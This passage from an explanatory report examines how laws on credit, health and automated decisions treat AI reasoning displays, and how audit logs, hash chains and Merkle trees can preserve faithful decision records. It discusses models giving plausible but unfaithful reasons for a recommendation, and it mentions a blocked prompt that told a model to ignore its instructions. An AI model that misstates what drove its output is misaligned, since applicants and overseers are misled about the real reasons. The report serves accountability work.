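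If the provider includes a reasoning display, officers will probably use it to interpret the recommendation. A provider whose tests show that the display often omits influential factors should therefore warn the bank in the instructions. The warning could help the provider comply with Article 13, but the bank would also learn from it not to copy the display into letters to customers.

Article 13 and the logging duties apply to lending systems from December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, and lawyers could dispute whether it has any effect before the high-risk classification rules apply.

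### Refusing credit in the United States

The US duty is older and requires less explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell them how to request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

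The official commentary on Regulation B says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. "Length of employment" could therefore be a complete statement of reasons for a US version of the loan refusal, as long as it is true and nothing else was a principal reason.

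Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system to refuse an application must disclose a principal reason even if it looks odd. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car, which the lender must disclose even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The same principle would require a lender to disclose that the address was a principal reason. That could be embarrassing and might expose unlawful discrimination, which is part of why the duty is useful.

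Lenders have established ways to find these reasons when they use a conventional scorecard, which gives points for each factor. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and selects the factors with the largest shortfalls. A language model does not assign points that the bank could compare. The bank could ask its assistant for the four principal reasons, but the reply would be an explanation produced after the decision. It would probably look exactly like a compliant notice, but the bank would have no grounds for treating it as accurate without further tests.

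Counterfactual tests could provide those grounds, but the bank would have to change details in combination as well as one at a time. Seven months in a job might lead to refusal only for applicants with large debts, so testing either factor alone would miss their combined effect. The bank would also have to decide how large a difference a factor must make to count as a principal reason.

The officer's involvement complicates this duty too, because under the commentary, the reasons for a decision made by judgement depend on the factors the person actually reviewed. An officer who studies the file and refuses the loan because of the short employment history can truthfully give that reason, even if the address influenced the assistant. If the officer just accepts the recommendation, the assistant's reasons matter. Both cases can produce the same letter, so the lender needs some evidence of what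 the officer did.

### Do the US circulars on algorithms still stand?

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars applying these rules to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders had to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. A second circular (2023) concluded that lenders using AI could not choose reasons from the checklist in Regulation B's sample forms if those reasons did not accurately describe the refusal.

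According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The withdrawal removed a clear official warning to lenders that can't explain their models. It did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, which still require those lenders to give specific principal reasons.

In January 2026, the CFPB also withdrew a 2023 statement about lenders considering an applicant's immigration status (*Withdrawal of Joint Statement on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, 2026). The withdrawal does not concern algorithms or the reasons lenders must give.

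### Can a doctor check the recommendation?

US law excludes software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it reissued on 29 January 2026.

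A product must meet this condition to stay outside device regulation, but the condition doesn't give patients a right to reasons. A product that fails it may still be lawful, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. The guidance is nonbinding, and developers may use another method if it makes independent review possible.

The FDA recommends giving clinicians much more than an account of one recommendation. They should know what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. They should also get a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated it, including the data used and the results of clinical studies. For the individual patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected data.

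In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests treatments for a patient with end-stage kidney disease. It identifies the practice guidelines behind its suggestions and describes how the patient's information matches the criteria for each treatment. It also shows whether any expected information was missing from the medical record. The clinician can check this against the guidelines and the record.

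A reasoning display could explain how the patient matches the guidelines, but it would not normally include validation results, which the developer would have to provide separately. A long trace might also conflict with the FDA's advice to avoid information overload by putting the most relevant information first and offering more detail as needed.

It is less clear whether the display has to be faithful. Suppose an assistant recommends a drug because of a pattern it learned in training, but its display cites a guideline that the patient happens to satisfy. The clinician reads the guideline, checks the patient's record and agrees with the recommendation. Although the display misrepresents how the software reached its answer, the clinician has made an independent judgement, which is the purpose of the criterion.

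But the law refers to the basis for the software's recommendation, and here the clinician reviewed a different basis. The FDA also advises that the inputs not omit material information, and that clinicians be able to understand how the logic was applied to the patient. These passages favour requiring a true account. In practice, a reviewer could spot a missing guideline much more easily than a hidden influence, so an unfaithful display with good sources might well pass.

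Xu and colleagues found a more obvious problem, a trace that did not reflect a changed detail about the patient. A clinician who relied on such a display would review the wrong facts. The FDA's recommendation to show patient-specific information would help only if the software copied that information directly from the record instead of having the model restate it.

The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticised the guidance for not addressing AI, although the guidance lists AI among the methods that developers should describe. At a public briefing in March, an FDA official was more direct, saying that a product that uses a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it "can sufficiently enable" independent review, according to the FDA's transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*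 (2026). The agency has no specific recommendations for usability tests to demonstrate this, but it may ask a developer for usability evidence.

That leaves developers considerable freedom to choose their evidence. Counting how many wrong recommendations doctors catch would test independent review more directly than asking them whether they find the display helpful.

Even an excellent display cannot meet the criterion if the doctor has no time to use it. The FDA excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, partly because urgency increases *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Software that predicts a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours fails for this reason. The official at the briefing said that not every 24-hour prediction would fail. Covington notes that the guidance still does not define when a decision is time-critical.

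### California and Colorado

Two US states have rules on automated decisions that take effect for businesses on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls their thresholds "vastly different", and the difference matters for any product with a human reviewer.

California's regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as employment, housing and lending. On request, a business must explain the technology's logic in plain language, so that the consumer can understand how the technology processed their information to produce the output. The business must also explain how it used that output in the decision. An inaccurate explanation would not give the consumer that understanding, so the regulations seem to require explanations to be accurate as well as readable.

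Many reasoning displays will fall outside these rules. A business can avoid them if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. California's privacy law also exempts much of the personal information that banks handle under federal financial privacy law. The rules are more likely to apply to an employer that lets an assistant reject job applicants without real review than to the bank.

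Colorado's law covers more of these cases. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the state's 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect. The new law applies when a system's output materially influences an important decision, including by recommending an outcome. The duty still applies when a human makes the decision, if the recommendation affects the result.

After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to send the consumer a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. It must also provide a simple way to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. Most of this would come from an event log rather than a reasoning display.

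Consumers can also ask for meaningful human review, to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider available, relevant primary evidence, must not default to the system's output, and needs enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output. In the loan case, the reviewer would read the employment record and the credit file as well as the display. If the display omitted the effect of the address and the reviewer had no other information about it, they would not understand the principal factors, even after reading the file carefully.

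The law does not expressly require the deployer to tell the consumer the principal reasons for the outcome, but draft rules that the state's attorney general issued in August would have gone further. Under those rules, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, a deployer would not comply if it could not "accurately explain the principal reasons". Fisher Phillips, another law firm, warns employers in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that they could not use a tool for Colorado employment decisions if its vendor could not supply those reasons. But a language model can always generate some reasons, so the test is useful only if regulators insist that the reasons be accurate.

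The August wording may not be in the final rules. The attorney general issued an interim draft on 6 October and must adopt the rules before 1 January, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* and industry comments on the draft. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that several provisions still go beyond the law, and asks for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general has promised only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law itself.

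Colorado also treats trade secrets differently from the EU. A deployer may withhold a trade secret if it tells the consumer that it has withheld information. Under the GDPR, the secret goes to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. Colorado's provision doesn't require that step. A Colorado consumer would know that something was missing but would have no immediate way to find out whether it mattered.

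Lenders can use their federal refusal notice for Colorado if it also contains what Colorado requires. They must keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years after the decision, which would cover the customer who complains a year later.

### Which duties would a false reason breach?

Suppose the address produced the recommendation, the display gave the short employment history as the only reason, and the bank copied that reason into its refusal letter. The table shows how each lending or consumer law would apply to that refusal, assuming the law covered it. For the FDA, the table uses a comparable case, a drug recommendation with a false explanation.

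| Duty | Who must provide what | Would the false reason breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller must give the person an understandable account of what the system actually did | Yes, if the decision was solely automated |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to the person | Probably, though the Article does not expressly demand the true cause |
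| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider must enable the deployer to interpret the output | Possibly, if the instructions do not warn about the display |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender must give the applicant the specific principal reasons | Yes, unless the officer really decided on the employment history |
| FDA independent-review criterion | The developer must enable the clinician to review the basis of the recommendation | Not necessarily, if the clinician can check it against the record and guidelines |
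| California's regulations | The business must explain how the technology processed the consumer's information | Probably |
| Colorado's law | The deployer must describe the system's role and offer meaningful human review | Perhaps not in the first notice, but the review would be inadequate if the reviewer could not learn the principal factors |
| Colorado's August draft rules | The deployer must accurately explain the principal reasons | Yes |

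The duties that most clearly prohibit false reasons do little to help customers discover them. A US refusal notice can state a reason in as few as three words, such as "length of employment", and the applicant cannot tell from them whether the lender checked that reason or copied it from a screen. The FDA's approach gives clinicians much more to check, but they could use that material to confirm a good recommendation without learning what produced it.

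Regulation B excuses inadvertent errors in refusal notices only if they are mechanical, electronic or clerical and the lender shows that they happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent them. A bank that copied the display in good faith but had never tested whether the display gave the real reasons would find that hard to show.

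## How do established audit trails keep records complete and unaltered?

To show that it had reasonable procedures, the bank needs records that an outsider will believe, even when they make the bank look bad. Drug makers, hospitals, brokers and airlines have dealt with this problem for decades. Someone may alter an entry afterwards, or an event may never be recorded, and a rule that prevents one may not prevent the other.

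### Medicines

Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records that the FDA requires companies to keep. Its section *Controls for closed systems*, published on eCFR, applies to systems whose access the company controls. Software must generate a time-stamped audit trail to "independently record" when operators create, change or delete data. If a laboratory technician enters a failing purity result of 94% and later changes it to 98%, the new figure must not hide the old one. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the result, and FDA inspectors can review and copy the trail.

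Inspectors often summarise what they want from a record as ALCOA: attributable to a person, legible, contemporaneous (made at the time), original and accurate. A reasoning summary from the day of the refusal is contemporaneous but not original, and an explanation the assistant generates a year later is neither contemporaneous nor original.

IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025) notes that the FDA applies enforcement discretion to some of Part 11's audit-trail provisions, meaning it doesn't normally act on a breach of those provisions alone. Companies must still follow the underlying rules on which records to keep.

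The EU's counterpart is Annex 11 of its guidelines on good manufacturing practice. The 2011 version asks manufacturers to consider, based on risk, keeping an automatic record of changes and deletions. It also asks them to document the reason for each, so the technician would have to explain the change to 98%. A draft revision from July 2025 is 19 pages long, up from 5, according to Maruccia's *EU GMP Annex 11 Ch.4 & Annex 22*.

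The European Commission published a draft Annex 22, on AI, at the same time. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the draft ruled out generative AI and language models for critical manufacturing tasks. The draft did not allow them on condition of better logging. GMP Publishing also reports that the European Medicines Agency is reassessing the exclusion after many respondents supported allowing them. No final text had replaced the draft by August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). The software vendor Scilife says the agency's inspectors aimed to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of the year.

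### Health records

ISO 27789 is an international standard for audit trails of electronic health records. The draft of its third edition, *Health informatics — Audit trails for electronic health records* (2026), requires the system to create an entry each time anyone reads, creates, updates or archives a patient's information. Each entry identifies the user, the patient, the action and the time.

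In one of the draft's scenarios, a newspaper prints a photograph of a celebrity in hospital. The privacy officer searches every access to the patient's record and finds one outside the scheduled check-up times. Two nurses were on duty, and after some investigation one confesses. The log narrowed the search, but establishing what had happened required an interview.

The log contains only identifiers and links, not medical details. The health record system keeps the old and new values of each field separately, so the privacy officer can check who opened a file without reading its contents. Patients are entitled to enough information to work out who has seen their record and when.

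To keep the trail complete, the draft also says the audit system must log every time it is switched off or not working, and must be able to report which audits are running. A reviewer can then tell whether a gap in the log reflects a lack of activity or a logging failure. The system also records any action taken on the audit trail itself, which makes it harder for an administrator to alter the trail unnoticed. The organisation responsible for the log decides how long to keep it, but that should be long enough to support the health record throughout its life.

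The revision mainly aligns the format with DICOM, a standard for medical images. Voting closed on 5 June 2026, and ISO's *Health informatics* (2026), the draft's catalogue page, lists publication for October 2027. The format can already record an AI assistant as a "user", because the term includes software processes. If the system knows both the person and the process, the entry must identify both. When a doctor asks an assistant to summarise a patient's history, the log would therefore show that the assistant opened the file for that doctor, but not how the assistant interpreted it.

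### Securities

US brokers must keep business records under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Until 2023, a firm that kept them electronically had to use "write once, read many" storage, which nobody can overwrite or erase. According to the SEC's answers to firms' questions, a firm may now use ordinary editable storage instead if the system keeps an audit trail from which the firm can recreate the original of any record that someone changes or deletes.

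The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, states in *Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022) that a brokerage firm must be able to hand over a record together with its audit trail. According to Forvis Mazars' *Know Your Obligations for Preserving and Providing Records* (2022), the firm must keep many types of record for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. It must keep the main ledgers for six years.

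These rules apply only to what counts as a record. As of July 2026, regulators hadn't said whether an AI prompt or its output counts, according to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026). In August, PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reported that there were still no retention rules specific to AI. Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, see good arguments on both sides, since a prompt may be just a command to software or may work like an internal memo. They advise cautious firms to allow only approved platforms that save both prompts and outputs.

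Plyler (2025) explains in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* that a chatbot's output may count as correspondence or another regulated communication, depending on who receives it. Shumaker's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* reports that FINRA's 2026 oversight report also stresses logging prompts and outputs and tracking versions. A reasoning trace is harder to classify than text sent to a customer, because the broker did not write it and the customer never receives it.

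### Aircraft and cars

An airliner carries one recorder for flight data, such as speed, altitude and control positions, and another for cockpit sound. Sensors and microphones feed them throughout the flight, so the pilots do not choose what to include. The airline owns the recorders, but official investigators take them after an accident. US law generally bars the investigators from publishing the cockpit audio, though they can release a transcript.

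Flight recorders overwrite their oldest data. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The aircraft landed safely, but its voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it before it recorded over the emergency. Newer voice recorders keep 25 hours.

Cars that can drive themselves have a similar device. UN Regulation No. 157, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver steering. It requires each car to have a recorder that logs when the system starts and stops, when it asks the driver to take over, when it suppresses the driver's input, and when it detects a collision or a severe failure. Each entry must include the date, the time to within a second and, where relevant, a reason from a fixed list. An investigator must also be able to identify the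 software version in use at the time.

The listed reasons are short, such as "driver not present or unbuckled". They are still useful, because a seat-belt sensor can establish that a driver was unbuckled. The list has no entry for why the software misjudged a bend. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party agreed that the recorder's main purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control, and that liability was secondary.

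The regulation is stricter about missing records than any of the other regimes. The driving system cannot start unless the recorder is working. If the recorder fails on the road, the system must normally prompt the driver to take over at once. A lending assistant built on the same principle would stop making recommendations whenever its log failed.

UN regulators adopted broader rules for fully autonomous vehicles in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these vehicles must also store safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight. A proposed amendment to the draft, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, would require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a parallel draft under which manufacturers must provide the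 data in standard formats, with the information needed to interpret it. An encrypted reasoning block that only its provider can open would not meet that requirement.

| Regime | What it captures | What makes the record | Who holds it | How long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines (Part 11) | Creation, change and deletion of required records | Software that logs operators' actions automatically | The company | At least as long as the underlying record | The company and FDA inspectors |
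| Health records (draft ISO 27789) | Who opened or changed whose record, and when | An audit system that also logs its own outages | The organisation responsible for the log | That organisation decides | Authorised reviewers, and patients can learn who saw their record |
| Securities (Rule 17a-4) | Business records and communications | Staff write many of them, and the storage system preserves the originals | The broker | Three years for many records, six for the main ledgers | The broker and its regulators |
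| Flight recorders | Flight data and cockpit sound | Sensors and microphones | The airline, then accident investigators | The last 25 hours of flight data, and 2 or 25 hours of sound | Mainly investigators |
| Driving recorder (UN R157) | Activations, handovers, overrides, collisions and failures | A recorder fitted to the car | Whoever has the car | No fixed period: new entries overwrite the oldest once storage is full | National law decides |

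### How a fingerprint reveals a changed entry

Write-once storage prevents changes, but a company that uses editable storage needs a way to prove that nobody has rewritten its log. The usual tool is a *hash function*, a calculation that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly create another file with the same one.

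A *hash chain* links the entries of a log by including the previous fingerprint in each new one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function and h(i) is the fingerprint after that entry. As a toy example, let H multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the new entry and keep the last two digits. Starting from 0, the entries 5, 8 and 3 produce the fingerprints 05, 43 and 04. If someone later changes the 8 to a 9, the fingerprints become 05, 44 and 11, so the third fingerprint changes even though the third entry is the same. A forger could easily find entries that bring the toy example back to 04, but has no practical way to do this with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

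Suppose the bank's log shows that the loan officer accepted the recommendation after four seconds. A manager who changes this to four minutes must also recalculate every later fingerprint, or an auditor would notice the mismatch, but a manager who controls the whole log can do that in moments. The manager could also delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes verification. The chain protects the log only if someone outside the bank already holds a recent fingerprint to compare it with.

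It also helps if each entry contains a document's fingerprint instead of the document itself. The bank can then delete a customer's file when data protection law requires it, without breaking the chain.

### Proving one entry out of a million

Now the customer wants proof that the log contains the entry about their refusal. With a hash chain, the customer would have to recalculate the chain up to the last published fingerprint, so the bank would also have to provide all the later entries, which concern other people.

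A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. With four entries, A to D, the bank calculates a fingerprint for each, then one for each pair, and finally one for the two pairs together, called the root:

root = H( H(H(A), H(B)), H(H(C), H(D)) )

The bank publishes only the root. To prove that C is in the log without showing the customer the other three entries, it provides C, the fingerprint of D, and the combined fingerprint of A and B. The customer calculates the fingerprint of C, combines it with D's, combines the result with the combined fingerprint of A and B, and checks that this gives the published root.

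The proof stays short as the log grows because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries has 20 levels below the root, and the customer needs one hash from each. With SHA-256, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, and a log twice the size would need only one more hash.

### Timestamps and witnesses

The bank can send the root to an independent timestamping service, which adds the date and signs the result. The signature shows that the entries existed by that date, but not when the events happened. A reason the bank invented on Friday for Monday's refusal could still get a genuine Friday timestamp. The bank therefore has to send a new root often, perhaps every few minutes, to leave little time to invent or change entries before they are timestamped.

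A dishonest bank could also keep two versions of its log and show the root of one to the regulator and the root of the other to the customer. Both versions would pass every check described so far. To prevent this, several outside *witnesses* can store the roots and compare them. They can also require proof that each new version of the log contains all of the previous one.

Websites use digital certificates to prove their identity, and since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has required new public certificates to appear in logs built as Merkle trees. Anyone can monitor these logs for fraudulently obtained certificates. The logs don't stop a certificate company from issuing a false certificate, but they make it difficult to do so secretly.

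### False entries and missing ones

Hash chains and write-once storage protect false entries as well as true ones. If the model generates "I have checked the credit file" without having requested the file, and the bank logs that sentence, a hash chain will show only that nobody has altered the sentence since it was logged.

The chain of fingerprints also can't reveal an event that was never logged. If the officer phoned a colleague about the customer, or the bank ran the assistant three times and logged only the last recommendation, the chain would still pass its check. Numbering the entries helps only if the software issues each number before the result is known, because hiding the first two runs would then leave a gap in the sequence.

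The established regimes deal with missing events more through operating rules than through mathematics. The driving system will not start without its recorder, and the hospital's audit system must log its own outages. A second record held by someone else can also reveal missing events. If the credit agency's log shows three requests for the customer's file and the bank's shows one, the bank needs to explain the difference.

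### A fingerprint for a private trace

Fingerprints could solve one part of the problem with hidden reasoning. A provider that refuses to release a trace can still commit itself to the text on the day, so that nobody has to take its word for it later. It would work like this:

1. The model generates the trace, T. The provider adds the request number and the model version to it, and chooses a long random number, r.
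2. The provider calculates c = H(r, T) and sends c to the bank along with the recommendation.
3. The bank puts c in its own log, and an outside service timestamps it.
4. A year later, a court orders disclosure. The provider hands over r and T, and anyone can calculate H(r, T) and compare the result with c.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a bank could work out what a short trace said by calculating the fingerprints of many likely texts until one matched.

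If the two fingerprints match, the text is the one the provider committed to on the day of the refusal. The provider could in theory have committed to an invented trace, but it would have had to do so within seconds and before anyone complained. A match doesn't show that the trace gives the real reasons for the refusal. The fingerprint also can't be used to recover a deleted trace, so it would be useless to most complainants if the provider kept its copy for only 30 days.

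The encrypted blocks that providers already return come fairly close to this. The bank can keep one from the day of the refusal, and Green found that Anthropic's server rejects any block that has been altered. But only the provider can run that check. With a published fingerprint, the bank, the customer's lawyer and the court could each check for alterations themselves.

A provider could disclose part of a trace and keep the rest private. If it gave each of the forty sentences its own random number and arranged them in a Merkle tree, it could reveal only the sentence about the customer's district and prove with at most six hashes that the sentence came from the trace. That might settle some disputes over trade secrets, but someone independent would still have to read the whole trace to check that the provider had not picked a flattering sentence.

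### Who makes the record?

In most established regimes, the recorder is separate from the party it records. When a technician changes a result, software logs the change. A nurse who opens a celebrity's file cannot stop the audit system from logging it. Brokers are the main exception, since many of their records are their own emails and memos, and the rule that covers them mostly stops them from rewriting these later.

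The separation is rarely complete. A drug company runs its own software, and a carmaker builds both the driving system and the recorder that monitors it. Inspectors and approval authorities exist partly for this reason. But the technician who makes a change still can't choose to keep it out of the trail.

A reasoning display lacks this separation because the same model produces both the recommendation and the account of how it got there. Its training may also have rewarded accounts that look respectable. Having a second model write the summary doesn't help much, because it sees only the first model's text.

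The bank can achieve separation for some facts. If its own software stands between the model and the credit database, that software can log which files the model requested and what the database returned, regardless of what appears in the trace. The bank can't record the model's reasons this way, because methods for reading a model's internal activity are still too crude. The counterfactual test comes closest, because someone other than the model changes the address and observes the result.

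A stored reasoning trace is most like a cockpit voice recording. The recording is good evidence that the captain said the flaps were down, but the captain may have been mistaken. Investigators check the captain's statement against the flight data recorder, which gets the flap position from a sensor. An investigator who has only a reasoning trace has no separate record to check it against.

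## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed?

The bank can make part of that separate record itself, because its software handles everything the model receives and everything the loan officer sees.

Kroll argues in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) that traceability requires records of how and why people built a system, and of what it did. Cobbe, Lee and Singh draw on English administrative law to reach a similar view in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. An English court reviewing a public body mostly asks how the body reached its decision, for instance whether it considered every relevant fact and ignored irrelevant ones. The court can often answer that without knowing what an official was thinking. Similarly, a reviewer who has the loan file exactly as the model received it can see that it contained an address, and ask why.

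Cobbe, Lee and Singh insist that the record cover "what actually occurs", because daily practice tends to drift from written procedure. If the bank's manual tells officers to open the credit file before refusing anyone, the record should show whether this officer opened it. They also warn against recording everything, which is expensive, exposes customers' private details and can give a reviewer too much to read. The record should therefore include only fields that serve a purpose.

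### Observed and asserted entries

An entry is *observed* if software outside the model recorded the event as it happened, and *asserted* if it rests on text the model generated. For example, if the bank's software logs a request for the credit file at 10:42:12, that entry is observed. An entry based on the sentence "I have checked the credit file" in a reasoning trace is asserted.

A single entry can include both an observation and an assertion. The bank's software can observe that the screen showed a sentence about short employment, but the claim in that sentence is still the model's assertion. Other entries rely on what the provider reports, such as which version of the model answered, or on what the customer states on the form, such as how long they have had their job. The record should mark the source of every entry so that an investigator who finds two entries in conflict can judge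 which one to doubt.

### The fields and the reasons for them

The bank can use an existing format from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording what software does. The basic unit is the *span*, a record of one operation with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists fields for model calls, document searches and tool use. The format is still changing. Wang (2026) reports that the project moved it to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by 21 August.

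Under OpenTelemetry's format, logging software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. A bank that keeps this default would have a log of times, model names and token counts, but not the customer's application or the recommendation. The bank would do better to follow what OpenTelemetry recommends for live systems that handle sensitive data, which is to store the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and put a reference to it in the log.

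OpenTelemetry's format has separate fields for the model the software requested ("gpt-4" in its examples) and the model that produced the response ("gpt-4-0613"). A bank that logged only the requested model could not tell which version had recommended refusal. OpenTelemetry also cautions that the logged provider name may be wrong, since some services pass requests on to other companies' models.

The bank's standing instructions to the model can affect the decision more than anything in the customer's file. A line such as "be cautious about applicants from districts with high default rates" would change the investigation, so the record needs the full text of the instructions or a version number that can be used to find it. The record also needs the model's settings, including the *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and the limit on the length of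 the reply. The log should also record why the model stopped, because a reply that hit the limit may be incomplete.

The record must include the exact text sent to the model, including anything the officer typed. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the record of each retrieved document should include at least an identifier and a relevance score. The bank should add a version number or a fingerprint of the text, because someone may later edit the lending policy under the same name. It should also keep both the model's request to each tool and the result. If the credit agency has corrected its file since the refusal, an investigator who looks it up today will see different data from what the model received.

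If the bank can get the reasoning trace, it can store it. Otherwise it can keep the encrypted block and, if the provider agrees to supply one, a fingerprint of the readable text. The record also needs a separate field for the text displayed to the officer, who may have seen less than the provider returned.

The bank has to decide how to turn the assistant's reply into "refuse" or "approve". *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026), which proposes a detailed specification for decision records, requires a fixed, versioned rule for this step, with no model involved. The bank could, for example, make the assistant put one of the two words in a set field. If a second model interpreted the reply instead, its errors would be mixed up with the first model's.

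OpenTelemetry's list of operations does not include human review, so the bank has to add the officer's action. It should log who the officer was, what they opened, what they decided and any reason they wrote.

The record also needs a field for the policy in force, so that a reviewer can see which rule applied and challenge it. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) describes a system that screens requests to small language models. When the system blocked a request that told the model to ignore its previous instructions and then asked how to make a bomb, its log named the rule, "block_instruction_override". The bank would log the version of its lending policy that applied that day. A reviewer could then compare that version with the documents retrieved to see whether the model had used an old one.

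Finally, every entry needs a time. Times put the events in order, and they show how long the officer spent on the case.

### The record of the loan refusal

Suppose the bank kept this record of the refusal. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Request sent 10:42:07, reply received 10:42:31, display opened 10:43:10, decision 10:43:14 | Observed |
| Model and version | Requested "lend-assist", answered by "lend-assist-0115" | Name requested observed, version reported by the provider |
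| Instructions | Version 14, full text stored | Observed |
| Settings | Temperature 1, limit of 8,000 tokens, stopped normally | Settings observed, reason for stopping reported by the provider |
| Input | Application for 12,000 euros, seven months in current job, postcode 4417 | Text observed, facts stated by the customer |
| Documents retrieved | Lending policy, version 9, section on employment | Observed |
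| Tool calls and results | Credit file requested once at 10:42:12, result stored | Observed |
| Reasoning trace | Encrypted block, 3,000 reasoning tokens | Block observed, count reported by the provider, contents asserted by the model |
| Text displayed | "Seven months in the current job is below the one-year guideline, so refusal is recommended." | Display observed, reason asserted by the model |
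| Output | Refuse | Observed |
| Human action | Officer 27 accepted the recommendation without opening the credit file | Observed |
| Policy in force | Lending policy, version 9, which treats under a year in a job as high risk | Observed |

An investigator can see from this record that the model received the right policy and the credit file. The application and the policy both confirm the display's statement that seven months is below the guideline. The record also shows that the officer spent four seconds on the display. But it doesn't establish that the employment history caused the recommendation, so the bank's auditor decides to rerun the case.

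### Why a rerun may give a different answer

The auditor might send the same text to the same model and get a recommendation to approve. That would not prove the record false, because a borderline application can get either recommendation by chance.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model pick the most probable token each time, but it does not guarantee the same reply to the same prompt. Mahale cites an experiment by He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies first diverged at the 103rd token. They differed because of the server's workload. A server processes many requests together, and the number in each batch slightly changes the rounding in its calculations. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can determine which one the model picks, and that changes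 the text that follows. With software designed to give the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same.

Some providers let the customer set a *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. OpenTelemetry says only that using the same seed makes the same result "more likely". *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, tells developers to check whether logging seeds makes results reproducible. It also tells them to store the model's intermediate calculations if reproducibility requires it, or justify not doing so, but a bank that rents its model has no access to those calculations.

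Changes by the provider cause a different problem. If the bank requests a general name such as "lend-assist", the provider can replace the model behind it without the bank changing its software. Requesting a dated version prevents this while that version remains available. Even then, the provider may move the same model to different hardware or update the software that runs it, and Mahale notes that either change prevents exact reproduction. The specification therefore calls for a record of both, which a bank could get only from its provider.

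The data may also have changed since the decision, so the auditor should give the model the stored credit file instead of requesting a new one. If the model requests something during the rerun that it did not request the first time, there will be no stored answer, and using today's answer would mix data from two dates in one test. The auditor should then stop the run and record why. Some tools should not run again at all, because a rerun could, for example, send the customer a second refusal letter. Mahale wants providers to label each tool as safe or unsafe to repeat, and to log each time a rerun skips an unsafe one.

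Once the provider retires a model, the bank can't rerun a decision unless the model is open-weight and the bank has kept the parameters, the software and a note of the hardware. A bank that rents a model could negotiate for access to each version until the time for complaints has passed. If it can't get that, it could test a sample of refusals in the week they happen and store the results, though this requires many extra calls to the model. Mahale points out that under the AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. However, an ordinary complaint about a loan might never be treated as a serious incident.

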